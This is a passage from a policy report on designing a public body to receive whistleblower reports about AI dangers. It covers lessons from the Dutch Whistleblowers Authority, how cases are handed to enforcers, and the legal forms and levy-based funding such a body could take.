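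AI has no obvious equivalent of NASA. CAISSI comes closest, but its position has become less secure just as it would be needed.

#### The Dutch experience

The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority advises and investigates but leaves punishment to others. Its sponsors in parliament wanted to place it with the National Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government. Senators objected to having an ombudsman investigate private employers, so lawmakers created a separate public body.

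The authority opened in July 2016 and had completed no investigations by the end of 2017. Its chairman left, and an outside review criticised how the organisation worked.

Combining advice with investigation was only part of the reason for the delay. The authority was also new and small, and it had to cover every employer in the country, from hospitals to banks. But because of the barrier between its advisers and its investigators, an adviser who has spent weeks understanding a case cannot investigate it. An investigator has to start again, and the worker may have to tell a painful story twice. In a team of 12, the same rule could keep the only specialist who understands the danger out of the investigation.

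Early advice should be left to a separate organisation so that the receiving body can use all its experts on the reports it gets. The receiving body should have its own power to demand records, because if it depended on an enforcement agency for evidence, that agency could choose which cases proceed.

#### Passing a case to an enforcer

When the body finds evidence of a crime or an urgent danger, it has to tell somebody who can act. It should normally send the records it has obtained and the question to investigate, but withhold the reporter's name unless the reporter agrees to share it. The enforcement agency can then gather its own evidence. If an emergency makes it necessary to share the name, the body should tell the reporter first if there is time.

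The law should also forbid officials to use a report against the person who made it, unless that person deliberately caused harm or lied in the report. The receiving body can't promise this on its own, because its promise would not bind another agency's prosecutors. The rule should not protect companies. If an employee reports that managers lied to a regulator, the regulator should be free to prove it from the company's files.

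### Legal forms and funding

Choosing a legal form settles many of these questions. The table describes how each form would probably work in a country like the United States, except for the international body.

| Form | Who controls its leaders | Usual funding | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agency, such as the NRC | The president appoints them with Senate consent and, after *Slaughter*, can probably remove them at will | Annual budget, fees or a levy | Demands records, tests models and orders halts | Open to pressure from the White House |
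| Unit in a ministry, such as CAISSI | A minister or senior official | The ministry's budget | Opens quickly and can compare companies' own reports | Superiors can redirect it or stop it publishing |
| Parliamentary office | The legislature | The legislature's budget | Investigates and informs lawmakers with the least presidential control | Cannot fine companies or halt models |
| Chartered nonprofit, such as Britain's CHIRP | Its own board | Grants, donations or a levy | Offers advice and can keep its distance from government | Cannot compel answers without a special law |
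| International body | Member states | Their contributions | Compares dangers across countries | Needs governments' consent to reach companies |

A parliamentary office looks more attractive in the United States since *Slaughter*, because the features that limit its power also help to protect it from the president. It would still face political pressure from Congress. The Supreme Court pointed out that agencies protected from the president tend to become more dependent on Congress, and a committee chair with a large AI company in their district could be as unreceptive to the office's work as any White House official. Congress could reduce this risk by appointing the director for a single long term and requiring leaders of both parties to agree on the choice.

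Such an office could not restrict a model's access to the internet or order new limits on its use. It would have to ask the Commerce Department or a court, which would delay action by hours in an emergency. The law could require the department to answer within 24 hours and give Congress its reasons if it refused.

For most reports, a protected desk inside a regulator is still faster. The parliamentary office would be most valuable as a second recipient, for people who distrust the regulator or whose report went unanswered. An inspector general can't fully fill that role, because the president can dismiss inspectors general too, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025. The statute would have to name both the regulator's desk and the parliamentary office as recipients.

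Raising money for the body would be easier than protecting that money from interference. The 12-person team outlined earlier would cost about $3.6 million a year. Five frontier developers could cover that with a levy of $720,000 each, less than the yearly cost of two well-paid engineers. Congress should set the levy by law and make it payable to the Treasury, so that no developer could withhold it during an inquiry. Congress should also approve the spending several years ahead, because the levy offers little security if a hostile official or committee can block the money each year.

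A nonprofit could rely on an endowment instead. At a spending rate of 4% a year, it would need $90 million to pay for the same team, not much more than METR raised in six months. It would have to refuse donors with large stakes in AI companies, which could exclude many of the people most willing to give.

An international body would be the hardest to create. No single government could close it, and it could take reports about a company that had moved risky work to a country with weaker rules. But its inspectors, like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, could enter a country only under an agreement with that country's government. The states with leading AI companies would have to let foreigners examine some of their most valuable secrets. A network of national bodies that exchange de-identified warnings would require much less of them, and two countries could start one.
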